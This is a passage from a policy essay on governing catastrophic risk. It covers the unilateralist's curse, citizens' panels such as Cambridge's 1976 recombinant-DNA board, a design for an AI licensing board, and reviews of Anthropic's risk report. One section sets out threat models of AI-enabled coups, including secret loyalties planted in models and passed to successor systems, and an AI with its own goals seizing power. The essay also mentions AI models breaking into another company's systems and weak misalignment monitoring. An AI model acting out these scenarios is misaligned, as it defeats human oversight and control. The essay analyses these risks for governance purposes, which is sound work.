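| One developer chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
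| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

If all five developers must agree, each has a veto, and the most pessimistic one decides for everybody. If the project is a vaccine that would save 100,000 lives, a 41% chance of blocking it means 41,000 lives lost on average. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A veto makes sense only if going ahead by mistake would be much worse than stopping by mistake.

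These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they use similar safety tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared test misleads all five, and that their remaining errors are independent, so that each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The chance that at least one proceeds falls to about 27%, but the chance that three agree to proceed rises to about 5%. Requiring three approvals is still much safer than letting any developer proceed alone, but the extra approvals give no protection when the same test has misled everyone.

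The curse is sometimes a reason for putting one body in charge, and the table partly supports this. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting. But the tallest person may be a bad judge, and in the table, one developer deciding alone lets through over ten times as many dangerous projects as a majority vote. So the curse is a better argument for shared decisions than for a single controller.

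A vote among the five developers might still be biased, because people who think a technology is too dangerous are less likely to acquire the means to develop it. Somebody who believes superintelligence would kill everyone probably won't start a company to create it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and also ask whether a vote should include everybody the project would affect, but they do not settle either question.

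People who can't consult one another can still correct for the curse. Each person's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if everyone else decides against it, and their refusal would be evidence that the project is a bad idea. In one of the paper's examples, the values of projects and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, they should proceed if their estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 if one other person can act, and to about 1 if three others can.

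One objection is that many people who defied their colleagues turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most others with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse helped to correct for this.

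History is also a poor test for the worst risks, because nobody would survive to record a unilateral act that killed everyone. The model also relies on the optimistic assumption that everybody wants the common good. A company that expects to profit from a project may be more likely to overestimate the project's safety than to underestimate it, so the error rates for dangerous projects could be higher than those in the table.

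### How AI could help a few people take power

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power because the group would need far fewer people to cooperate. Hadshar develops the argument in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), noting that the project to build the first atomic bombs had 130,000 workers at its peak. If AI systems could do such work, nobody would have to persuade all those people that the project was acceptable.

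Suppose a plot to seize power needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems replace all but 20 of those people, the chance rises to 82%. Real plots don't always need so many helpers, and a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. Even then, the plotters needed most soldiers not to resist, whereas they might not have to persuade machines.

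Hadshar describes several ways a few people could gain control. A government could train military AI systems to obey its leader instead of the law. Somebody at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models then pass on to later systems they help build. A country or company that was far ahead in hacking could take control of others' military systems.

A small group might also gain control without a coup, making the important decisions while elections continued. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less financial reason to look after ordinary workers. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances designed for human speeds would still work when large numbers of AI systems are acting much faster.

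There are good reasons to doubt that such a takeover is likely. Hadshar acknowledges that democracies rarely turn into dictatorships and that mature democracies almost never have coups. This is only partly reassuring, since past coups depended on human helpers, and the argument is that future ones might not. More importantly, several companies may stay close in ability, so that none gets a decisive lead. Armed forces may also refuse to use systems they can't check, and powerful people who would lose from a takeover have strong reasons to resist it. Someone who took over one government would still be far from controlling the world.

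We can't reliably estimate the probability of this danger. Recent signs that AI is speeding up research at one company make it more plausible that a developer could pull far ahead, but they don't show that the lead would last or that an army would hand over its weapons. The danger is still serious enough to affect how governments design AI controls, even though the evidence is too weak to predict that it will happen.

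A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI, because few humans would be available to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then take power itself. Replacing human helpers with AI would therefore make the AI harder to control, as well as making the plotter harder for other people to stop.

### Stopping reckless actors and correcting the controller

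A central authority could stop a reckless developer whom nobody else can stop. But it will make mistakes, and these accumulate. If a single controller has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each dangerous project, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten projects is 65%. If approval instead requires three of five independent judges, each with the same error rate, the chance is about 8%. A single controller that learns from its mistakes would do better than 65%, but it can learn only if somebody notices them.

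Outsiders sometimes notice a failure first, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. If one organisation had run both companies' systems and kept its failures secret, as nuclear officials did, the public might not have heard about the incident for decades. The global policing that Bostrom imagines in his vulnerable world paper has the same problem, since the police might be able to silence anybody who reported their abuses.

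The danger depends largely on whether the authority can only stop projects or can also carry them out. A regulator that can only forbid training runs has no powerful AI of its own to use against the legislature that created it. A single national project that built all the most advanced systems would have both authority and the means to resist losing it. But a regulator that blocks every company except one has in effect created a single project and put that company in charge of it.

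Decisions to stop can also follow different rules from decisions to go ahead. If a dangerous virus may have escaped from a laboratory, it makes sense to let one official halt the work at once. The halt may be a mistake and may delay a useful vaccine, but other people can review it the next day. Speed is a much weaker reason to let one person release a virus or order a nuclear first strike, because a review the next day may come too late to prevent the harm.

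## What citizens' panels can decide

A citizens' panel gives ordinary people the time and information that survey respondents usually lack. Organisers usually choose the members by lot. The members hear evidence, deliberate, and make recommendations or, less often, decisions.

### From the lottery to the vote

The EPFL AI Center, which organised a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, says the country's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. Forty people took part. A lottery is hard to rig because nobody can choose in advance what forty random residents will think. But people who accept an invitation may have more free time or stronger opinions than those who ignore it, so even a fair draw doesn't guarantee a perfectly representative group.

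Panel members read briefing materials meant to be balanced, discuss them in small groups, and question experts who disagree. A citizens' assembly then drafts recommendations and votes on them. A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, measures individual opinions instead. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, participants rate a set of proposals from 0 to 10 before the briefing and again at the end.

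Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues argue in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* that a good sample should show what the whole population would think if it could deliberate. Larger samples do this more reliably. If 60% of a country would support a ban after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 40 would have a majority for the ban about 87% of the time, and a random panel of 200 more than 99% of the time. However, it is easier for 40 people to write a report together.

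### The Cambridge review board

The best-documented lay panel on a feared catastrophe met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976. Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA, the technique whose dangers scientists had discussed at Asilomar the year before. The laboratory would have P3 containment, the second strictest of four levels. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, learned of the dispute from a newspaper story. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Vellucci changed the scientists' question from how to do the research safely to why anyone should do it in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

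After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the members himself instead of drawing lots. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) wrote that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

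The nine people he named included the city's health commissioner, a specialist in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer and a businessman who had once been mayor. None was a research biologist, but they knew more about medicine and city politics than nine randomly chosen residents would have. One of the nine, Sheldon Krimsky, worked on environmental policy at Tufts University and was already close to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had criticised the research.

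Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants and request laboratory plans and reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Cambridge Day, the members met twice a week for four months and operated like a jury. They cross-examined experts for and against the research. They set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering because they considered them outside their instructions.

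In December 1976 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions. Most importantly, all P3 experiments would have to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. Laboratories would also have to train their staff, test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect any that had survived in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, said the rule about weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. The board had chosen among experts' proposals.

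In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton reported praise from the biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Praise from both sides is good evidence that the board had been fair. Meselson's one reservation was that the rule for P3 laboratories was strict enough for P4 experiments.

The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and on 7 February 1977 adopted the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3 laboratories using weakened bacteria could provide. It also set up a permanent committee to review proposals and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure of their laboratories.

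Later experience suggests that the board was right to allow the research and that some of its precautions were unnecessary. One correct verdict proves little, since a coin toss between allowing and banning would have been right half the time. The board's reasoning is more informative. It said in its report that the risk of universities losing money or researchers had never been an issue in its deliberations. Scientists would have found that risk hard to ignore. Ignoring it was an advantage when the only question was whether the work was safe, but a panel that must also decide whether the work is worth the danger has to take lost research into account.

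Time's *Doomsday* called the new rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones. But David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that they barred him from doing experiments in Cambridge that the federal guidelines allowed.

By 1979 the permanent committee had lost too many members to enforce the rules, which a 1978 ordinance had inadvertently repealed. This came to light when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory in the city. Biogen helped the city write new rules, which passed in 1981, and accepted inspections and health monitoring. It also agreed to sterilise its waste after the reconvened board found that some nearby buildings still had leaky wooden sewer pipes. The board's concern about the drains proved justified the following year, when a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

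Feldman and Lowe (*Consensus from Controversy*, 2008) argue that the strict ordinance unexpectedly helped to establish the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. Biogen's internal papers partly support this. One executive preferred Cambridge because it had already been through its dispute over the technology, while neighbouring towns might still ban it. But the company also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules can't be the whole explanation.

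### Panels on AI

In October 2023 the political scientist Baobao Zhang and the Center for New Democratic Processes held the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI. According to Brookings, forty randomly selected residents met online over eight days. George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI* reports that they heard from experts and discussed possible harms from AI in public administration, health care, internet search and face recognition. Zhang's *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024) cites Sam Altman's return to OpenAI as proof that executives have the final say over decisions that affect billions of people.

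A larger exercise followed in October 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. If the participants' opinions change and the control groups' do not, the event is a more likely cause than the news.

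Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues used the same design to test how learning about AI affects people's opinions. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that participants who learned about particular uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of them overall. Arnesen, Tai and Serban studied a deliberative poll that Stanford ran with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, they likewise say that such polls can make people more optimistic about AI.

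A control group can show that taking part changed people's minds, but not that their views improved. Participants may have corrected mistakes, or they may have absorbed the outlook of whoever briefed them. Because AI experts are more optimistic than the public, we would expect participants to become more optimistic in either case. Someone who learns that an algorithm handles benefit claims well has learned very little about whether people could control a much more capable system.

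Sponsors have usually promised only to listen. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 people which risks from AI mattered most to them, an exercise closer to a survey than a panel. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* reports that OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them. Later, about 150 randomly selected Europeans spent three months on a panel about democracy, with AI as one topic among several, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said these would "inform" its work, which does not commit it to any specific action.

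None of these exercises had catastrophic risk as its main subject. The Swiss assembly came a little closer, since its 20 proposals covered meaningful human control of AI as well as privacy and transparency, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. But it is hard to find any panel drawn by lot that has considered whether a company may train a far more capable model. The nearest precedent is still the Cambridge board of fifty years ago.

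### Whether the experts steer the panel

Panel members learn most of what they know about the subject from the experts who brief them, so a critic might say that the experts still make the decisions. Newig reviewed 92 studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* and found substantial evidence that experts influence what panels recommend, partly through how they frame the problem and partly because members defer to authority. Newig doesn't think this is always bad, since a panel that ignored the evidence would be useless. The influence was strongest when time was short, the subject was highly technical, or the organisers chose experts secretly or from only one side. Panels with plenty of time, neutral facilitators and experts who disagreed were able to reinterpret the advice and reach their own judgements.

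The Cambridge board had most of these protections, but a panel on AI might not. The subject is highly technical, the companies hold much of the evidence, and the panel may have little time if people want an answer before the next training run.

Michigan shows how a panel with real power can go wrong when it hears only one opinion. In 2018, 61% of the state's voters approved a commission of ordinary citizens to draw electoral districts, a job that politicians had used to help themselves. Officials drew the 13 members by lot from a final pool of 180, according to The Conversation's *How well can ordinary citizens exercise a political function*. The law professor Sam Bagenstos found that the commission's first maps treated the parties very fairly, according to a summary of his work in Equality by Lot's *Bagenstos on sortition in the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission* (2026).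 But a federal court struck down several districts in and around Detroit as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders.

The commissioners had hired one outside lawyer on voting rights. Their experts told them, wrongly, to keep the Black share of the voting-age population in these districts between 35% and 45%. The commissioners had doubts and Detroit residents objected loudly, but the commission followed the advice. Bagenstos concludes that the commissioners needed both lawyers who disagreed with one another and the confidence to decide between them, and that technical training alone would not have fixed the problem.

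Thirteen people who all follow one lawyer are only as reliable as that lawyer. Suppose the lawyer is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the commission hires a second who is equally good and makes independent mistakes. The second lawyer would then disagree with four out of five of the first one's errors. The commissioners still wouldn't know who was right, but they would know they had to think about it. If both lawyers had learned the same mistaken rule, hiring the second would not help them catch that mistake.

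Some evidence also suggests that panel members respond to reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that when people spoke in favour of a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move towards it, and more so if they justified their view well. Making a new argument had no such added effect. This eases the worry that members defer blindly, but a well-justified argument can still be wrong, and in Cambridge the scientists who favoured the research also had the more polished case.

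### Time and permission

Citizens' panels are slow. The Economist's *One city's concern* blamed the Cambridge board for seven months of delay. The actual effect was smaller, because Harvard's laboratory would not have been ready until May or June anyway, although MIT had laboratories standing idle. Anthropic's two-month postponement of its next model would have ended before a board like Cambridge's was halfway through its meetings.

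Cambridge dealt with the problem by stopping the riskiest work until the board had reported. Such a pause is sensible when a wrong approval could be irreversible and waiting does little harm. It works badly in an epidemic, when infections can double in days. A panel can instead settle the principles before an epidemic starts, such as when a government should close schools. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly on AI in Britain. The assembly would save the months that organisers spend setting up a new panel, though new members would still need time to learn.

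Another objection is that people outside the room never agreed to let the panel decide for them. Fishkin answers that a good sample shows what everyone would think after deliberating. That is a reason to take a panel seriously, but it doesn't give the panel authority, because people haven't agreed to something just because they would agree to it after eight days of briefings. A panel also can't count on persuading everyone else. Van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* and found only tentative evidence for most effects on people who had not taken part.

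A French survey discussed by Equality by Lot found that 67% of respondents thought it was good for citizens to take part in citizens' assemblies, but only 50% trusted the assemblies. About a fifth of all respondents distrusted them and called them a scam that lets politicians buy time. People have good reason to believe this when a government asks an assembly for recommendations and then ignores them.

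Voters or an elected body can give a citizens' panel the authority it lacks. Michigan's voters created their commission and gave it the final decision. In Cambridge, the elected council created the board, debated its proposals and made them law. Residents who disliked the result could vote against the councillors.

### What to ask a panel

Panels are less suited to estimating the danger than to the other three tasks in controlling a risk. Forty people who hear the same briefing share its mistakes, and they can't learn in a few weeks to calculate the chance that a virus escapes. They can still ask the experts why their figures differ, which may reveal assumptions that nobody had questioned.

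Panels are also poorly suited to carrying out decisions, since inspecting laboratories takes skill and years of attention. But they could help to check the people who do this work. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), the political theorist Samuel Bagg proposes juries that would decide only whether a government decision resulted from capture. If the jury said yes, the decision would be overturned or reviewed. Bagg argues that random selection works best for simple tasks that need little training, and giving a yes-or-no verdict is much simpler than writing a safety code.

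Citizens' panels can make some decisions if an elected body has authorised them and the question is clear. For example, a board of nine could decide in four months whether a laboratory may open under a given set of conditions. If asked how the world should govern AI, the members would depend on whoever supplied the options.

Citizens' panels are best suited to judging how much the possible outcomes matter, because experts have no special authority on that question and members drawn by lot seldom have a fortune or a career at stake. A panel could hear what a new AI system might do for medicine and how it might go wrong, and then decide how much risk the benefits are worth. Members would have time to consider the risk both as a percentage and as odds, which matters because survey answers about extinction changed enormously with the format. If 41 members each wrote down the highest risk they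 would accept, the legislature could use the median, as Galton did with guesses of an ox's weight, because a majority would consider any other limit too high or too low.

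## Safeguards for delegated expert power

Once legislators have decided how much risk is acceptable, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' panel, somebody has to apply their limit to particular projects. A legislature could give this job to a board of nine specialists and require anyone who wants to train an AI system above a certain size, or make a virus more dangerous, to get a licence from the board. The board would know far more about the science than the legislators, who would therefore need ways to notice its mistakes without repeating its work.

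### When to delegate

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out principles for this kind of body in *Unelected Power* (2018). He thinks too much government power is already in unelected hands. Under his principles, a legislature should insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if it can state the agency's goal clearly, the public's wishes about that goal are fairly stable, and politicians would be tempted to abandon it. The agency should not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses. According to OMFIF's review of the book, *Delegating power to the governors* (2018), Tucker's rules for designing such agencies cover purpose, procedures, principles, transparency and accountability, and emergency powers.

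Central banks are the usual model for delegating power to experts. A government that sets interest rates itself may cut them before an election and leave the inflation for later. For this reason, British governments since 1997 have chosen the inflation target and let the Bank of England set rates. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in a public letter. Catastrophic risks create a similar temptation, since the harm from a dangerous project may come only after the next election.

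Anyone can look up the inflation figures every month, and a central bank that has set interest rates badly can change them. A licensing board would get much less feedback, and it could not undo its worst mistakes.

Preventing financial crises, another job of many central banks, is the closer comparison because these crises are also rare and hard to predict. Regulators in several countries failed at this job before 2008. According to Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, Tucker thinks delegation has gone too far in some areas, but agencies responsible for financial resilience may have too little protection from politics. The central bank comparison therefore supports creating the licensing board but gives little reason to expect it to do well.

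### A licensing board, part by part

The board's mandate should include a numerical limit on risk as well as an aim, because otherwise its members will decide how much danger is acceptable. Limiting the risk of each project is not enough, because the risks add up. If each project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing over a million people and the board licenses 100 a year, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 1% a year, or 18% over twenty years. The legislature could instead cap the total risk at 0.1% a year and let the board divide it among the applicants. The drawback is that a cap implies more precision than the risk estimates have. They are so uncertain that the law must also specify which part of the estimated range the board should use. Using the top of the range would be cautious but would block many harmless projects.

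Rules on appointment and removal make it harder for one government to fill the board with people who agree with it. If the board has nine members who serve nine-year terms, and one leaves each year, a president who serves four years can normally replace only four of them. The president can dismiss a member only for a stated reason, such as misconduct. Under these rules, an honest member with poor judgement might stay for most of a decade, and a newly elected government would have to work with people its opponents chose.

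To prevent capture, board members should own no shares in the companies they license, and should not work for them for some years after leaving the board. This rules out many of the best-informed candidates. The same rules should cover any outside evaluators the board relies on. If each evaluator has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a company that may try four has a 59% chance of getting at least one pass, while a company that must accept the evaluator the board assigns has a 20% chance. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has itself proposed a rating and assignment system to stop "evaluator shopping".

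The board should publish its reasons for each decision, including its risk estimate and any dissent, so that outsiders can find its mistakes. Writing reasons takes time, and people who expect criticism tend to write defensively. Some details might also help a criminal, as biologists feared with the bird flu papers.

Scoring members' forecasts would give them the track record that experts on catastrophes lack. They could state how likely it is that a laboratory will report an infection this year, or that testers will break a new model's safeguards within three months. If they give a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated events and 12 happen, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the forecasts were right, 12 or more would happen only about once in 300 tries. But scoring couldn't test the most important forecasts. If the board licenses 50 projects at a supposed risk of 1 in 10,000 each,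 and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, there is still a 95% chance that nothing goes wrong.

A standing team would argue the opposite case on every major decision, to guard against the groupthink that left Britain with a pandemic plan only for influenza. It needs its own access to the raw data, since a team that reads only the board's summary will inherit the board's errors. The team would cost money, and colleagues may stop listening to people whose job is to disagree. After failing to foresee the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence created a unit like this, which still existed when Hamas's attack surprised the country in October 2023.

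An applicant whom the board refuses for no good reason should be able to go to court. Because appeals cause delay and judges know less than the board does, judges should normally check only whether the board followed the law and considered the evidence, and not estimate the risk themselves. A company has a strong reason to challenge a refusal, but the people whom a virus might kill will seldom know that anybody applied for a licence. If only companies can appeal, judges will sometimes allow dangerous projects that the board refused, but will never be able to block any that it approved by mistake. The opposing team should therefore be able to appeal against approvals. Even then, Tucker warns in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, courts can't cure a democratic deficit, because citizens still cannot vote the regulators out.

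In an emergency, one official could halt a project immediately. The order would lapse after 14 days unless the full board extended it, and after 90 days unless the legislature did. These limits stop a temporary power from becoming permanent, but an order could also expire while legislators were still debating a real danger. Renewal can also become a habit. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

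All the board's powers would end every five years unless elected members voted to renew them. This is the main protection against delegation turning into guardianship, because experts could not keep their power just because nobody acted to remove it. But lobbyists could time their campaigns to the vote, and a deadlocked legislature may let a useful law lapse. In July 2023, American rules on protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists expired because Congress failed to renew them, and inspections stopped. The law should therefore settle what happens if there is no vote. If the ban on unlicensed projects is permanent and only the power to grant licences expires, a deadlock stops dangerous work instead of allowing it. Companies would then want the vote to happen, although opponents of all such research would have a reason to prevent it.

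Few of the elected members who vote on renewal will understand virology or machine learning, but Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak argue that non-experts must judge experts at some point. *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs* (Harrison, 2024) explains their reasons: a society can't keep adding layers of experts to check the experts below, and small groups who review only one another may collude. Bendor thinks non-experts can judge where there is a clear record of success and failure, as with climate models. The board's record would be much less clear, so elected members would depend heavily on the scored forecasts and on what the opposing team told them.

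### AI oversight in Europe and the United States

The European Union has some of these safeguards. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangers, and companies can challenge its fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

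But the Act does not require a licence for training, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission therefore has little power over a dangerous training run in California until the company wants to sell the model in Europe. European specialists surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues in 2024 largely agreed that AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical details. They also thought more citizen participation was desirable but less likely.

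US federal law has nothing comparable. The White House accord of September is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and assessments of their frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. These laws are mainly about disclosure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants Congress to copy them and an Illinois measure into federal law, then override the states.

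Two bills in Congress would go further. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, the Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* says that these assessments would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The bill sets rules on assessors' conflicts of interest, requires a yearly check on whether there are enough independent assessors, and provides for limited court review. The author worries most that a shortage of assessors could work like a ban.

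The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That test works better for a familiar danger such as a fire than for an unprecedented AI system, where the catastrophe itself may be the first proof that the danger was imminent.

The other bill, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information before they deploy a frontier model. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile account, says the department could nationalise the technology if it thought a disaster likely enough. A review before deployment would still come after training, so it would miss any harm a model did inside the company.

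### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 also covers the earlier stages. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the model, and outside evaluators would work inside the company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that a qualified agency would set thresholds and block models that were too capable for their safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent. This agency would be similar to the licensing board, but it would choose the thresholds, so it would also decide how much danger to accept.

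Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, since the White House forced two of its models offline in June under few public rules, but it is still a good idea. Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

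Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). An administrative process only partly addresses this problem. Fixed terms, an opposing team and a renewal vote would help more, and Amodei could add them without changing the rest of the plan.

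Other critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. It also says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's ties don't show that its findings are wrong, and several of those findings have embarrassed Anthropic. Accenture's contract is more worrying because, if the reported figure is right, a strict verdict could put about $200 million a year in payments at risk.

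Hot Air objects that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. A threshold this low could burden smaller rivals that pose less danger. But a much higher one could miss dangerous models, because developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less computing. The board would need some freedom to change the figure.

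Amodei's most unusual proposal is a speed limit. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and explain that the effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped pacing could gain a year or two. The exact figures depend on one uncertain model, but the explanation is convincing, so the waiting period would probably have to be much longer to be useful.

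Companies can also comply with a rule only on paper. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a different one for its real decisions. Amodei writes in his essay that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Yet according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model. Legislators will learn more about the company's position from the bill it lobbies for than from the essay.

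### Accountability for what stays secret

Most of these safeguards assume that outsiders can see the evidence, but they often can't, as with Anthropic's postponement of its next training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original date or will see when training starts. Tech Trenches still believes that something moved, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. A licensing law could create the same incentive by punishing false statements to the board.

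Some evidence should stay secret, such as the recipe for a dangerous virus, but the public can still hold decision-makers accountable indirectly. Its legislature sets the rules for secrecy, and outsiders with security clearance inspect the secret evidence and report whether the decision was sound. In Britain, for example, an independent lawyer reviews the terrorism laws, reading secret material and publishing reports on how ministers and the police use their powers.

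The law could let the licensing board keep secret the methods that would help somebody cause harm. It would not let the board hide its conclusions, the fact that it was withholding something, or how far its conclusions depended on what it withheld. Somebody with no stake in the secret would decide what to withhold, and each secret would have a review date. The inspectors would answer to the legislature, not to the board or the companies.

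Citizens would still have to trust the inspectors, who may come to think like the people they inspect. A second team of inspectors that works separately makes this less dangerous.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Two reviews that METR published in October and November 2026 show how much outside scrutiny a private arrangement can provide. Both covered Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of its own models, which includes a review by Claude. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and let METR read a fuller one.

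The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was the lighter of the two because the reviewers worked only from the internal report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which nobody outside the company would have known without access to the internal report.

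Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor points in response to its comments. But even an unused veto weakens the evidence. If half of all reviews were favourable and companies quietly vetoed half of the unfavourable ones, two thirds of the published reviews would be favourable. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many reviews went unpublished.

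In November, METR had much more access. Its staff studied internal data and interviewed researchers for about 11 weeks, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the data. A second opinion is most valuable in such cases, but the redactions made one impossible for the public. METR's spring report on four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had required less trust. It states that no hidden information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

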